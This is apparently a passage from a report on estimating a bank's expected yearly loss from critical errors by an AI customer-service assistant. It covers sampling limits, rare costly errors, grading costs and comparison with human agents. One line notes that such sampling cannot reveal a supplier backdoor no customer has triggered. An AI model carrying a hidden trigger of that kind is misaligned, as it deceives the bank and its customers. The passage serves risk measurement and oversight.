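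The most serious weakness is that the sample will probably miss rare, expensive errors. Suppose one conversation in 2 million leads to an error that costs $400,000, and staff catch 80% of these too. Such errors add $80,000 a year to the expected loss, but a sample of 3,000 graded conversations has only a 0.15% chance of containing one. By the rule of three, a sample with no such errors is compatible with up to 2,000 of them a year, so the grading is almost no help in estimating this part of the risk. The bank should report it on a separate line, using near misses, complaints and deliberate attempts to make the assistant fail, and should not present $120,000 as the total.

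The calculation doesn't require any of the supplier's secrets, because the bank has its own conversation logs and cost records. But the calculation can't reveal a backdoor that no customer has triggered.

The estimate is most useful for choosing controls. If a second check raised the share of errors that staff catch from 80% to 90%, the expected loss would halve to $60,000. The bank could justify spending up to $60,000 a year on the check, or more if it also stopped severe errors. Adding the check would not change a benchmark score. The bank should repeat the planted-error test from time to time, since staff who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one.

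Suppose the supplier updates the model, and experts find nine critical errors in a new sample of 3,000 conversations. The estimate rises to $180,000, but the new model may be no worse. If two equally good versions made 15 errors between them, the new one would make nine or more of them about 30% of the time. A sample of 3,000 can reveal only a very large rise in the error rate. For an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 0.2% to 0.3%, experts would have to grade about 39,000 conversations from each version.

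The metric can be gamed. If a reviewer decides that two of the six errors were not critical, the expected loss falls to $80,000. The bank should keep the reviewers independent of the team that runs the assistant and save the borderline cases for an auditor to review.

At five minutes per conversation and $80 an hour, grading the sample costs $20,000. Repeating it every quarter would cost $80,000 a year, two-thirds of the loss the bank is trying to measure. For a small bank with 100,000 conversations a year, the expected loss would be $6,000 at the same error rate, but grading the sample would still cost $20,000. Small companies will probably need to share results with others that use the same product, or buy them from someone who tests it for many customers.

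**Audit and decisions.** The bank can report a loss in dollars per year alongside its losses from fraud or failed payments. To judge whether the assistant is worth keeping, it also needs a reference rate for comparison. If human agents made critical errors in 0.3% of the same conversations, and colleagues caught 80% of those errors, the expected loss without AI would be $180,000, and the assistant would be an improvement.

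Whether the estimate is precise enough depends on the bank's limit for these ordinary errors. If the limit is $300,000 a year, the whole interval from sampling error falls within it, and more grading would be a waste. If the limit is $200,000, the bank can't tell whether the assistant meets it. Grading 12,000 conversations instead of 3,000 would narrow the interval to between $77,000 and $179,000, if the error rate stayed the same, but the extra grading would cost $60,000.
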